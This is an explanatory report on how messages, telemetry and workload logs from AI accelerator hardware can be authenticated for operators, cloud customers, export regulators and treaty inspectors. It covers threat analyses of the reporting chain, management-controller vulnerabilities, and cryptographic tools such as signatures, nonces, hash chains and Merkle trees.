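# Authenticating messages and logs from AI compute hardware

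## What AI hardware reports and who relies on it

An AI data centre produces a constant stream of messages about which chips it holds, what software they run, how busy and hot they are, and which jobs they have done. Most of these messages are meant to help operators keep the machines working, but other people now want them too. Companies that rent the machines want to know that nobody has tampered with them, export officials want to know where restricted chips have gone, and researchers have begun to plan how states might check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Authentication means giving these readers good grounds to believe that a message came from the chip identified in it and that nobody changed it on the way, and how hard this is depends a lot on who the reader is.

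### The parts of an AI server

An accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in training or running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA is the main supplier. They sit in a server, called the host, which has an ordinary processor and an operating system. The operating system commands the accelerator through software called a driver. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how NVIDIA's security features fit together on a fairly standard machine with two 84-core AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. Data pass between the processors and the GPUs over links called PCIe, and between GPUs over a faster link called NVLink.

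Each GPU also contains several small control processors. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that runs inside the chip, before the firmware can start. The GPU System Processor handles start-up and day-to-day management. A third, the Secure Processor, has sole access to a key that NVIDIA burns into the silicon during manufacture, and it appears to produce the chip's signed reports about itself. Because the firmware is secret, Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this from patents and intercepted traffic.

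Cloud companies usually divide a host into virtual machines controlled by a program called the hypervisor, which can normally read the machines' memory. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) prevents this by having the processor encrypt its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's two recent generations of GPU can join a CVM if the host's Intel or AMD processor supports CVMs.

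The server board also has a management controller, a small separate computer that administers the server even when the main operating system is off. Cisco's guide to one of its GPU servers lists hardware inventory, health, logs, alerts and control of start-up among the controller's functions. The controller can send reports out of the server without going through the operating system, but whoever controls it can also access the GPU's settings.

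### From a counter to a database

A GPU can report, for example, how busy its tensor cores were. These are the circuits that multiply matrices, and a hardware counter tracks their activity. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a page of its technical documentation, defines the reading as the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor circuits were active, averaged over an interval that is one second by default and a tenth of a second at the shortest. Averaging loses information, because a reading of 0.2 could come from a fifth of the chip running at full utilization for the whole interval, or from the whole chip doing so for a fifth of it.

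Firmware is the next layer. Some GPUs have a GPU System Processor, which does management work that the driver used to do. Its firmware files come packaged with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The host therefore supplies the software that runs inside the chip, although the chip won't load files without NVIDIA's signature.

The driver then passes readings to a monitoring program on the host, such as NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). DCGM's central process, the host engine, collects the requested readings, records when it collected them and keeps each sample for a limited period. According to NVIDIA's introduction to DCGM, *Learn*, a later query normally returns a stored sample rather than a fresh measurement. The samples are usually lost in a restart.

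A program called an exporter then makes the reading available outside the server, over the network. In the arrangement NVIDIA recommends for clusters that use the scheduling software Kubernetes, the exporter first looks up which job has which GPU and adds the job's details to the reading. A collector then picks up the result and writes it to a database. Omnia is a toolkit that installs and monitors clusters, and its *DCGM Metrics* documents a set-up in which this happens every ten seconds.

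Everything in this chain after the chip's own firmware runs on the operator's equipment, under the operator's administrators. Ordinary software features let an administrator pause collection for a whole host, which makes the readings come back blank, and let testers inject invented values to see whether the alarms work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log that would reveal this.

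### Three kinds of report

The tensor reading is an example of telemetry, which covers all readings of activity and condition, such as utilisation, power, temperature, memory errors and traffic on the links. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what one monitoring service, NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, gathers through a program on each host. The program sends telemetry continuously. It also sends a description of the machine once, and again whenever something changes. The description includes the serial number of each GPU, the driver and firmware versions, the network addresses and the time of the last restart.

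That description is a weak report of identity and configuration because it is text that software on the host has read and forwarded. Attestation is stronger because the device itself uses a key held in its hardware to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. Location checks can build on the same ability. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes servers at known places that send a chip a challenge, check the signature on its reply and use the delay to estimate its distance. Attestation does not cover how much work the chip has done.

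The remaining kind, the workload record, describes the work the hardware does. DCGM already keeps simple job records for the operator. O'Gara and colleagues describe more ambitious records for outside readers, which involve three tasks with different technical requirements. The first is to measure the amount of computation used in a training run. The second is to distinguish AI work from other work, or one stage of a model's development from the next. The third is to show a specific fact about a job, such as whether the training data included material on weapons or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

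### Four readers and their attackers

The operator, meaning whoever runs the hardware, uses the reports for maintenance. Its main concern is an intruder who has broken into the network or a host, or perhaps an employee running private jobs at night. The operator owns the path the reports take from driver to database and can defend it with ordinary security measures.

A cloud customer, by contrast, puts valuable data and models on machines it never sees. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, reports that customers no longer accept the cloud operator's word alone and expect continuous remote proof that the machines are genuine and behaving correctly. A customer with a CVM can get two signed reports, one on the virtual machine and one on the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes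 a system in which the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link only after attestation succeeds. These checks treat the operator's software and staff as untrusted, but the customer still relies on the operator for some things. As the Trusted Computing Group points out, for example, a serial number is reassuring only if the operator has accurately stated which machine was supposed to be doing the work.

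Export regulators have less reason to extend that trust. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A bill called the Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement. It is not yet law, but in early December congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Even when a chip's location matches its papers, regulators may object to who is using it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises a rule of 16 November that requires a licence for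 advanced GPUs bound for data centres that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

The operator is the suspected attacker here. It has administrator rights, controls the network and physically possesses the chip, so it can deceive the regulator at every step in the chain that protected the first reader.

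The treaty inspector is still hypothetical, because no such agreement exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the aim as confirming claims about the use of computing power without necessarily getting direct access to the details of a company's models. In one method, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting, the operator declares what its chips have been doing, and the inspector verifies those uses and adds them up. If the total is close to everything the chips could have done, too little capacity is left for a forbidden training run. The attacker is again the operator, but this time a patient state with its own laboratories may be helping it. The inspected state may also worry that the inspectors will invent evidence.

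A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects a customer's work from the operator, but its encryption also hides that work from a regulator, who may need to monitor the customer. In confidential mode, the H100 also disables its performance counters so that they cannot leak information about the work, which makes the reading of tensor core activity unavailable too.

### An example record

Suppose a verifier, the party who receives a report and must decide whether to believe it, gets a record that chip X performed N operations between 14:00 and 15:00. An inspector doing compute accounting would want roughly this record, and it draws on all three kinds of report. "Chip X" is an identity claim, N is based on telemetry, and the full statement is a workload record.

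N is less simple than it looks. The activity counters that NVIDIA documents give fractions of time or cycles and not numbers of operations, so somebody has to multiply the fraction by the chip's top speed, which varies with the clock rate and the number format, and then by the length of the period. In an example that NVIDIA prints, a test program drives an A100, an older GPU, at about 253 trillion operations a second while the tensor counter reads about 0.93. An hour at that pace gives

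N ≈ 253 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁷.

At this rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about eleven million chip-hours and so produce about eleven million such records. An operator that could leave some of them out could hide part of the run without altering the rest.

People can also disagree about N in good faith. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes model FLOP (floating-point operations), the unique operations that a training run requires, from hardware FLOP, the operations that the chips actually carry out. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a developer might declare 10²⁵ operations when its chips had done 1.5 × 10²⁵. Cryptography can't resolve that difference, so the two sides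 have to agree beforehand on what N counts.

### The cryptographic tools

Cryptography can show whether anyone has changed the record since its creation, and whose key was used to authenticate it. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a message of any length. Changing N by one digit gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash nobody can feasibly find two messages that have the same one. A hash sent with the record doesn't protect it by itself, because an attacker who changes N can calculate a new hash to match.

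A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. The sender computes a check value from the message and the key, and the receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A digital signature uses two keys. The signer signs with a private key that only they hold, and can give the public key to anyone because it can only check signatures.

The verifier still needs to know that a given public key belongs to chip X. It learns this from a certificate, which is a statement of that fact signed by someone the verifier already trusts, normally the manufacturer. Trust in the firmware follows a similar chain, in which each layer checks the next before it runs. This chain starts at the hardware root of trust, the fixed circuitry, code and secrets in the chip on which all its later security claims depend. Nothing inside the chip checks the root, so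 the verifier has to trust the company that designed it and the factory that made it.

A signature stays valid even after the message it covers is out of date, so an operator could answer a new request with an old reply. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs.

A MAC is often enough for an operator watching for intruders, since the operator has no motive to forge its own logs. A MAC can also work for a verifier who distrusts the operator if only chip X and the verifier share the key, because the operator then cannot forge the record. But everyone who can check a MAC can also make one. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, for example, the GPU and the driver inside the CVM derive their keys from a shared secret, as Gu and colleagues describe. That suits a customer who wants to keep the host out. But an operator that runs the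 CVM has the keys, so a regulator could not tell the GPU's messages from ones the operator forged.

If the regulator holds the key instead, the operator can claim that the regulator forged a damaging record, and a court or another government has no way to tell who is right. The regulator would also have to protect a secret key for each chip, and anyone who stole the keys could forge records for every chip.

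Signatures avoid both difficulties. The private key stays in chip X, and the regulator, the customer, the operator and any third party can check the record with the public key but cannot use it to sign a new one. The protection depends on how well the chip secures the private key and on what the chip signs. If software on the host supplies N and the chip merely signs it, the signature will be valid even if N is false.

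## Threat analyses: where a message can be altered

A threat analysis identifies what an attacker could do if they controlled one part of a system. An attacker has six options against a record that chip X performed N operations between 14:00 and 15:00. They can alter N, or forge a whole record for an hour in which the chip did something else. They can drop the record, delay it until it is no longer useful, or replay a genuine record from a quieter hour. They can also relay a verifier's challenge to a different genuine chip and return its answer.

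A signature made with chip X's own key reveals alteration and forgery, and a nonce reveals replay, but relaying can evade both checks. If a customer asks only whether a genuine GPU is handling its work, the operator can forward the question to a genuine GPU in another building, and the reply will be fresh and correctly signed. The customer can detect this only if it already knows which chip's key to expect, and even the right key doesn't show where the chip is. Signatures and nonces also don't prevent messages from being dropped or delayed, because a missing record has no signature to check.

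### From the chip to the database

The record starts in the chip's firmware, which reads the counters. An attacker who controls the firmware can supply a false N before anything signs it, and every later signature will cover the false figure. To control the firmware, the attacker must defeat the check on NVIDIA's signature or find a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA signed. In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a flaw in the start-up firmware of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs that let someone with a tenant's ordinary access write to settings that tenants should not be able to change. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of security flaws, describes a firmware misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. The entry lists the effect as denial of service, which would stop reports rather than falsify them.

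The counters are poorly protected against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a scheme built on today's counters as the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile user, because the counters were designed for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces. O'Gara and colleagues suggest measuring several quantities at once, such as clock cycles, memory transfers and energy, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. An attacker can also disguise the work without altering the counters. Adding irrelevant calculations may make a training run look like something else, and splitting the run between several cloud companies leaves each with an accurate record of a small job.

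A message can also be altered in the driver or the host's operating system. An administrator there can change N, invent a record or sign one with any key stored on the host without exploiting a security flaw, but an outsider would need one. heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported a batch of flaws in 2025 across NVIDIA's server platforms and networking products, most of which let attackers gain higher privileges. The most dangerous, in the BlueField line of network processors, also let them manipulate data. NVIDIA had issued patches, and heise knew of no attacks. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes a flaw in the system firmware of the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA AI computer, that could let an already privileged attacker run code and tamper with data.

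If the host is divided into ordinary virtual machines, the hypervisor has the same power over each of them. It can read a signing key from a machine's memory or change N on its way from the driver to the signing program. It can also save a copy of a machine and later restart the machine from it, so that the logging program signs two different logs for the same hour.

The last places a message can be altered are the verifier's own collector and database. Anyone who can edit the database can change N after it arrives, and if the verifier discarded the signature after checking it, nobody can detect the change. Keeping each signature with its record avoids this. Location checks also depend on the verifier's servers, which send the challenges and time the replies. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker could tamper with a server's clock, upset its calibration or flood it with traffic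 until it stops working. They recommend using many well-protected servers and repeating the measurements.

### What encrypted transport protects

A record crossing the network usually travels over TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. When a connection opens, the server sends a certificate and the two computers agree on new secret keys. They encrypt everything they send and attach a check value to each piece. If an attacker on the network changes a digit of N, inserts a record or repeats an old one, a check fails and the connection closes. The attacker can still drop or delay traffic.

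TLS protects a record from when the sending program encrypts it until the receiving program decrypts it. In the usual monitoring chain the sender is the exporter on the host, so if an administrator changes N before the exporter encrypts it, TLS delivers the false number unaltered to the collector. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, notes that a compromised orchestrator, the program that starts and connects the software in a cluster, can intercept messages before the application encrypts them. A logging program that runs under an orchestrator is just as exposed.

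The survey distinguishes three properties that people often conflate. Authenticity means that a message came from the sender it names, freshness means that it is recent, and provenance covers where its content originated and which components influenced it on the way. TLS provides authenticity and freshness between exporter and collector. The verifier also needs provenance to establish that chip X counted N and that nothing changed the count on the way.

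A recording of a TLS session is also no use as evidence in court, because both ends hold the session keys, as with a MAC.

### Inside a confidential virtual machine

Moving the logging program and its key into a CVM removes the hypervisor and the host's administrators from the path. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the threats this protects against, including a host administrator reading the machine's memory, theft of keys from ordinary virtual machine storage, and debugging tools attached from outside. The remaining threats it lists include vulnerable code inside the CVM, a malicious disk image, and a corrupt administrator of the service that checks attestations or releases keys. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through, for example, timing or power use.

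Vulnerable code is a serious gap because a CVM usually contains a complete operating system, the GPU driver and the software that answers customers' requests, as well as the logging program. As Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, standard CVMs are designed on the assumption that all of these components can trust each other. Suppose that at 14:20 somebody sends a request that exploits a bug in the customer-facing software and gains administrator rights inside the CVM. They can then change N or sign whatever they like with the logging program's key. The operator may find this harder to notice than on an ordinary machine, because the CVM's encryption also blocks the operator's monitoring tools.

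Attestation might not reveal an intrusion. Thijsman and colleagues divide attestation into four levels: the processor and its security hardware, the firmware, the core of the guest operating system, and the services and applications. The most basic attestations in use mainly cover the hardware and firmware, and describe only the machine's state at startup. Newer methods measure more of the software as it loads, but an attacker can still exploit a bug in a genuine program after it loads.

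A regulator has a further problem, because the operator it suspects may choose what goes into the CVM. Attestation helps only if the regulator has a list of approved software, rejects everything else, and makes sure the approved software gives the operator no way to log in. Even then, a bug that exposes the keys the driver shares with the GPU would let an attacker forge messages from the GPU.

One remedy is to divide the CVM into compartments. In the 2cVM design, each party's code runs in its own sandbox and can exchange data only through channels that all parties agreed on beforehand. The machine's attestation includes the list of channels. When Thijsman and colleagues tested a version on AMD processors, the slowdown ranged from almost nothing to about twofold, depending on how irregularly a program used memory. They also describe AccTEE, an earlier system that runs a program in a sandbox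 within a protected area of an Intel processor, counts its instructions and produces an attested log of the resources it used. That is close to a trustworthy N, but it covers only work on the processor, not on a GPU.

### Flaws in management controllers

The management controller can report the GPUs' power and temperature independently of the host, but its software has a poor security record, so it may not be a reliable check on a host that sends false data.

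In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software made by AMI. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker on the network could become the controller's administrator without a password, then control the server, replace its firmware or permanently damage it. SecurityWeek reported that AMI's software is in millions of devices from manufacturers including NVIDIA.

 

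SecurityWeek also reported that Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. AMI produced a patch, but each server manufacturer had to pass it on to its customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to be using, the first management controller flaw on that list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official US record, dates the listing to 25 June 2025 and gives 16 July as the deadline for applying the manufacturer's fix or, if none was available, stopping use of the product.

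Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU data centres, took a year to repair a different kind of flaw. Its controllers check a signature before they install new firmware, but a flaw disclosed in January 2025 let attackers install altered firmware anyway. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, recounts how researchers at the security company Binarly got past the fix, and then past the fixes for two further flaws disclosed in September 2025. On one of the boards they tested, their altered firmware ran even with the controller's root-of-trust feature switched on. The faults were in the code that checks the signature, so the researchers did not need to break the signature algorithm or steal Supermicro's key.

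Supermicro released another round of patches in January 2026, and Ivanov found that these worked. He was still concerned that the company had not replaced its signing keys and that, on one board, the new checks ran in the controller's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the controller might bypass them. In June 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credited security testers at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, with finding another flaw, which let an administrator permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro again responded with a firmware update.

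NVIDIA's multi-GPU boards have their own management controller, below the server's. The UAE Cyber Security Council's warning covered a flaw in the Hopper boards that let an administrator of the server's controller take over the board's controller. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists a flaw with the same effect in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, with data tampering as a possible result. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) reported that a remote administrator could change protected settings in a small control chip on the B300, which could also lead to data tampering.

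An attacker who has compromised a controller can interfere with reports in several ways. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference presentation on controller security, shows that some HPE and Dell controllers can read and write part of the host's memory without the host's operating system detecting it. The firmware on many products lets accounts below administrator level clear the event log. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked an upgrade of the controller's firmware and stayed in place, so the controller misreported its own configuration. Even an uncompromised controller can receive false information, because it does not authenticate the power supplies, network cards and other parts that send it information about themselves over the server's internal management link.

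Conversely, on some systems a host administrator can manage the controller without a separate password. An inspector who compares the host's utilisation figures with the controller's power figures therefore can't assume that the two sources are independent.

Operators can reduce the risk from outsiders by keeping controllers on a closed network, but many don't. In May 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers that responded to requests from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out password hashes before login, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). More than 30% of the hashes came from passwords weak enough to guess, and some of the affected servers belonged to GPU providers and still had their factory passwords, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*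 (2026). Disclosing hashes before login is part of the IPMI protocol's specification, so no patch can remove the weakness.

Moore's own scan, presented in August, found a similar number of leaking controllers. It also found that 22% of the devices that answered were probably decoys set up to attract attackers, so such counts should be treated with some caution. Private networks were no safer. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that before Moore's research, someone already inside a company's network could enter about 12% of its controllers without cracking a password, and that the newly discovered flaws raised this to about a third. Some of these flaws were in OpenBMC, an open-source controller system, and *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) gave details of them in September.

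### Withheld and delayed records

Whoever runs the host can always stop a record from leaving it. Under NVIDIA's threat model, the operator of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) can switch it off, block its network connection or refuse to start it. Putting the signing key in the chip doesn't prevent this, because the chip depends on the host for power and network access. The operator can also leave some chips out of its declaration, which O'Gara and colleagues call selective reporting.

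The verifier could treat every missing record as a violation, but chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough to produce innocent gaps. The number of gaps it tolerates sets how much an operator can hide. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips that each produce one record an hour, for a total of 2.4 million a day, and each chip works at the pace of the A100 example, about 9.1 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. If the verifier accepts 5% of the records as missing, the hidden capacity is

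0.05 × 2.4 × 10⁶ × 9.1 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations a day,

which is enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three months. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the same run would take more than twelve years. Measurements made outside the chip may help to show which gaps are innocent.

Delay matters most when timing is part of the evidence, as in location checks. A slow reply makes the chip's position less certain, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator could then assume the worst. Unusually fast replies are more dangerous because they make a chip seem closer than it is. An operator might speed up replies by sending them over a private fibre line or satellite link while the regulator's calculations assume the slower public internet.

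### How much each defence leaves open

This analysis assumes that every signed record includes a nonce and that the verifier has the correct public key. Whether an attacker can change or forge N without detection then depends on their position and where the signing takes place. In the CVM column, the GPU's driver runs inside the CVM.

| Attacker's position | TLS alone | Signature in host software | Signature in a CVM | Signature in the chip |
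|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Open | Open | Open | Open if the firmware supplies N |
| Driver and host system | Open | Open | Closed | Closed if the chip supplies N |
| Hypervisor | Open | Open | Closed | Closed if the chip supplies N |
| Management controller | Open | Open | Open where attestation omits firmware or settings it can change | Open where attestation omits firmware or settings it can change |
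| Software inside the CVM | Open | Open | Open | Closed if the chip supplies N |
| Network | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Collector and storage | Open | Closed if the verifier keeps the signatures | Closed if the verifier keeps the signatures | Closed if the verifier keeps the signatures |
| Anywhere, dropping or delaying records | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Signing closer to the chip reduces how much software the verifier has to trust. A signature in host software adds little for a regulator, since it protects against tampering on the network or in the database but not by the operator. Signing on the chip offers the best protection, but only if the chip supplies N as well as the signature. All the signature columns assume that nobody has physically extracted the key.

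### Attackers and their means

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers by their resources. The least capable are companies trying to avoid reporting rules or licence costs. They would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups outside government could also use commercially available equipment to read secrets from a chip's power use or disrupt its checks with sudden changes in voltage. States could go further and edit a chip's circuits in a specialised laboratory.

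The paper argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and that it would gain more by planting a weakness in every chip during design or manufacture. It concludes that hardware doesn't need to be unbreakable, but that cheating should cost companies and smaller groups more than compliance, and cheating by states should leave traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections.

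That argument depends on how much the attacker minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three settings from earlier work by Aarne and others. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A state that wants to remain in a treaty is probably a covert attacker, and tamper-evident hardware may deter it. A smuggler whose chips are already beyond the regulator's reach may have far less money but no reason to worry about broken seals.

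The claim that physical attacks don't scale also has an exception. O'Gara and colleagues consider a rule that limits how many chips an operator can connect, and observe that a few compromised devices could pass training data between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The operator wouldn't need to compromise every chip in either cluster.

Commercial threat models mostly classify attackers by their position. Forough and colleagues distinguish outsiders, other customers on the same machine, malicious infrastructure operators and compromised AI agents. NVIDIA specifies what each party to a deployment can be trusted with. The operator is responsible for keeping the service available but never sees the model's keys. This division of trust suits a customer who wants to protect a secret. But a regulator needs the operator's reports to be true and complete, and must also consider physical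 attacks, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

The same difference makes public severity ratings a poor guide for regulators. Cybersecurity Help rates the B300 flaw as low severity, and only an administrator can exploit it. Exploiting the flaws in the controllers on NVIDIA's GPU boards, or the one CoreWeave found, also requires administrator rights. Those rights are hard for an outsider to get, but an operator who wants to deceive a regulator already has them.

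### Likelihood and cost

A threat analysis can identify a vulnerability without showing how likely anyone is to exploit it. CISA's listing shows that attackers have exploited the AMI flaw, but not that they used it to falsify telemetry. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaw CoreWeave reported. This offers some reassurance about outside intruders but very little about operators, who would have no reason to report falsifying their own records.

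The known intrusions had purposes other than deceiving a regulator. Lava's researchers found one exposed HPE controller whose login page displayed a ransom demand for 0.3 bitcoin, and iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks on command. Both cases show that people do get into controllers and change what they display. Neither shows how often operators might deceive a regulator, and until recently regulators had no such reports to ask for.

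There is also little evidence on cost. One of the few figures comes from Moore, who used AI models to examine 282 versions of controller firmware from 40 manufacturers. In one month, the models processed 38 billion tokens (the small pieces of text they read and write). The work produced 123 confirmed findings. This suggests that a determined company could afford to search for new flaws, and the price will probably fall as models improve. But the operator would also have to keep thousands of false records consistent for months, and nobody has published an estimate of what that would cost.

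## Mathematical results: what signatures and linked records guarantee

The threat analysis assumed that nobody can forge chip X's signature without chip X's key. Cryptographers have defined this property precisely, and for some schemes they have proved that forgery is as hard as a well-studied mathematical problem. But the definition covers less than people often assume, so a verifier who wants a trustworthy log needs several further tools.

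### The definition of a secure signature

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set out what became the standard definition. It amounts to a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker chooses a message and receives a genuine signature on it. They can repeat this many times, choosing each message in the light of the signatures they already have.
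3. The attacker produces a message m* and a signature s*.

The attacker wins if s* passes the check and m* is not one of the messages from step 2. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has

Pr[attacker wins] < 1/p(k)

for any polynomial p, once the key length k is large enough. The attacker wins even if m* is meaningless, so a scheme that passes this test gives them nothing at all to work with.

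Goldwasser and colleagues justified letting the attacker choose what gets signed with the example of a notary who has to sign more or less any document a client brings in. A chip that signs whatever its host sends is in the same position. If its signature scheme passes this test, an operator could collect millions of genuine signatures on records designed for the purpose, and they would not help them forge a signature on a record the chip never signed. Some earlier schemes failed, including the basic form of RSA, where an attacker could get two harmless-looking numbers signed and multiply the signatures to get a valid signature on the product of the numbers.

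Goldwasser and colleagues proved that forging signatures in their scheme was as hard as factoring large numbers. Such proofs are conditional, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. They also cover only the algorithm, not the code that implements it, and the flaws in Supermicro's firmware checks were in the code.

The definition doesn't cover freshness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that presenting a genuine signature a second time is not forgery, so an operator who replays an old record hasn't broken the scheme. The definition also doesn't cover order, because the game treats each message separately. It doesn't cover completeness, because hiding a signed message isn't forgery, and it doesn't require messages to be true.

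### Nonces and counters

To restore freshness, the verifier sends a nonce r, and chip X signs its own identity, r and N together. Nobody could have obtained a signature on r before the verifier chose it, except by luck. If r consists of 128 random bits and an attacker has stored a billion signed replies to earlier nonces, the chance that one of them contains r is about 10⁹/2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁰. But the verifier has to send a request for every record.

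A counter lets a verifier detect repeated or missing records without sending requests to the chip. The chip numbers each record, increasing the number by one each time, and signs the record and number together. The verifier remembers the last number it accepted and rejects any record whose number isn't higher. If records 41, 42 and 44 arrive, the verifier knows that 43 is missing. But if nothing arrives after 44, it can't tell whether the operator is withholding record 45 or the chip hasn't made one yet. The counter must also keep its value when the chip loses power. Otherwise, an operator could reset it and get the chip to sign a second record 43.

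A record's timestamp can serve some of the same purposes, but only if the chip has a clock that the host can't set. The results in the table are for a chip without such a clock.

| Attack | Signature alone | Signature and nonce | Signature and counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering N or forging a record | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Replaying an old record | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Changing the order of records | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
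| Dropping one record from the middle | Missed | Exposed as an unanswered request | Exposed as a gap |
| Dropping the latest records | Missed | Exposed as unanswered requests | Missed, unless records are due at fixed times |
| Delaying a record | Missed | Exposed as a slow reply | Missed, unless records are due at fixed times |
| Relaying a request to another genuine chip | Missed, unless the verifier expects a particular key | Missed, unless the verifier expects a particular key | Missed, unless the verifier expects a particular key |
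| Supplying a false N before signing | Missed | Missed | Missed |

"Exposed" here means only that the verifier notices something wrong. An unanswered request could be the result of a broken network cable.

### Hash chains

With counters alone, each record depends only on its own signature, so somebody who later steals the key can replace record 43 and leave the rest as they were. A hash chain ties the records together. It starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros, and each step hashes the previous result along with the next record:

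h₁ = H(h₀, record₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, record₂)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Changing record 2 changes h₂, which changes h₃ and every later value. The latest value, called the head, therefore fixes the entire history, and one signature on the head and the number of records covers every record.

To prove this, suppose two different lists of the same length produce the same head, and compare the last step of each. If the inputs to H differ, they are two different inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible to find. If the inputs are the same, then the last records and the previous chain values match, and the same argument applies one step back. Because the lists differ somewhere, repeating the argument must eventually turn up two different inputs with the same hash. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) proves a result of this kind for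 signed, chained records against attackers with quantum computers, provided that the signature scheme and the hash function withstand such attackers.

A chain alone does not protect its records, because anyone who changes one can recalculate all the later values. The newest records are exposed until somebody signs the head or keeps a copy of it out of the attacker's reach. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for security logs that can serve as evidence, secures its chain this way once every 1,000 records. Its 1,000 tampering trials on a log of 10,000 entries included altered fields and deleted entries, but it claims to detect only changes made after the chain has been secured, and only while the signing key is safe. A chip that makes one record a minute would take almost 17 hours to reach 1,000, so its head would need to be secured much more often than every 1,000 records.

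Chains also reduce the number of nonces the verifier must send. Suppose the verifier sends one nonce an hour and the chip enters it in the chain. The chip can't have added any of the later records before the nonce arrived, because their hashes depend on it. When the verifier receives the next signed head, the chip must already have added those records. If the chip adds sixty records an hour, one request dates all sixty to within about an hour.

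### Merkle trees

Checking a single record in a chain is inconvenient because the proof has to include every step between that record and the head. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that for a log of 80 million events, the proof could take 800 megabytes. Their own design, based on a structure called a Merkle tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

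A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, is left. With eight records it looks like this, where h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together:

```
                  root
               /        \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
     h12       h34    h56       h78
     /  \      /  \   /  \      /  \
   h1   h2   h3  h4  h5  h6   h7   h8
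```

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the operator supplies the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root the verifier already holds, record 3 is in the tree. This is called an inclusion proof.

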